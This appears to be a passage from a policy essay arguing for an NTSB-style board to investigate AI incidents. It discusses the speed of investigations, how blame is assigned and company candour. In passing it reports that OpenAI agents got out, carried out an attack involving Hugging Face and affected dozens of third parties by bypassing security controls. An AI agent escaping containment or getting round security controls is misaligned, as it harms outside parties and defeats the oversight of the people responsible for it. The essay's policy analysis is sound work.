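Burlison's point about speed is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against a board that writes no rules. The NTSB has remained useful through several generations of aircraft because its job is to explain accidents, whatever the aircraft. Speed would still be a problem for such a board's investigations. The NTSB took nearly three years to explain Flight 587, and by the end of August 2026 OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use the model behind most of the Hugging Face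 attack. A board would have to secure the model in the first days. It would also have to publish early recommendations, as the NTSB did for TWA 800 and Flight 587.

Chilson is right that people made the decisions that let the agents out, but somebody has to establish which decisions. A court or the FTC does that only if a case reaches it, and then one side's lawyers try to prove fault while the other's try to avoid it. A settlement may leave the cause unexplained. An investigator who does not assign blame can instead ask whether other developers are running tests with the same weakness. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI said its agents had affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems.

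The worry about candour deserves more weight. Aviation law addresses it partly by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits, though the facts remain admissible. Under both bills, the board would not assign liability. These rules protect a company from the board's opinion but not from the documents the board makes public. Some companies would therefore disclose less than OpenAI did in August, while others would disclose more than they do now, because they are currently free to disclose nothing.
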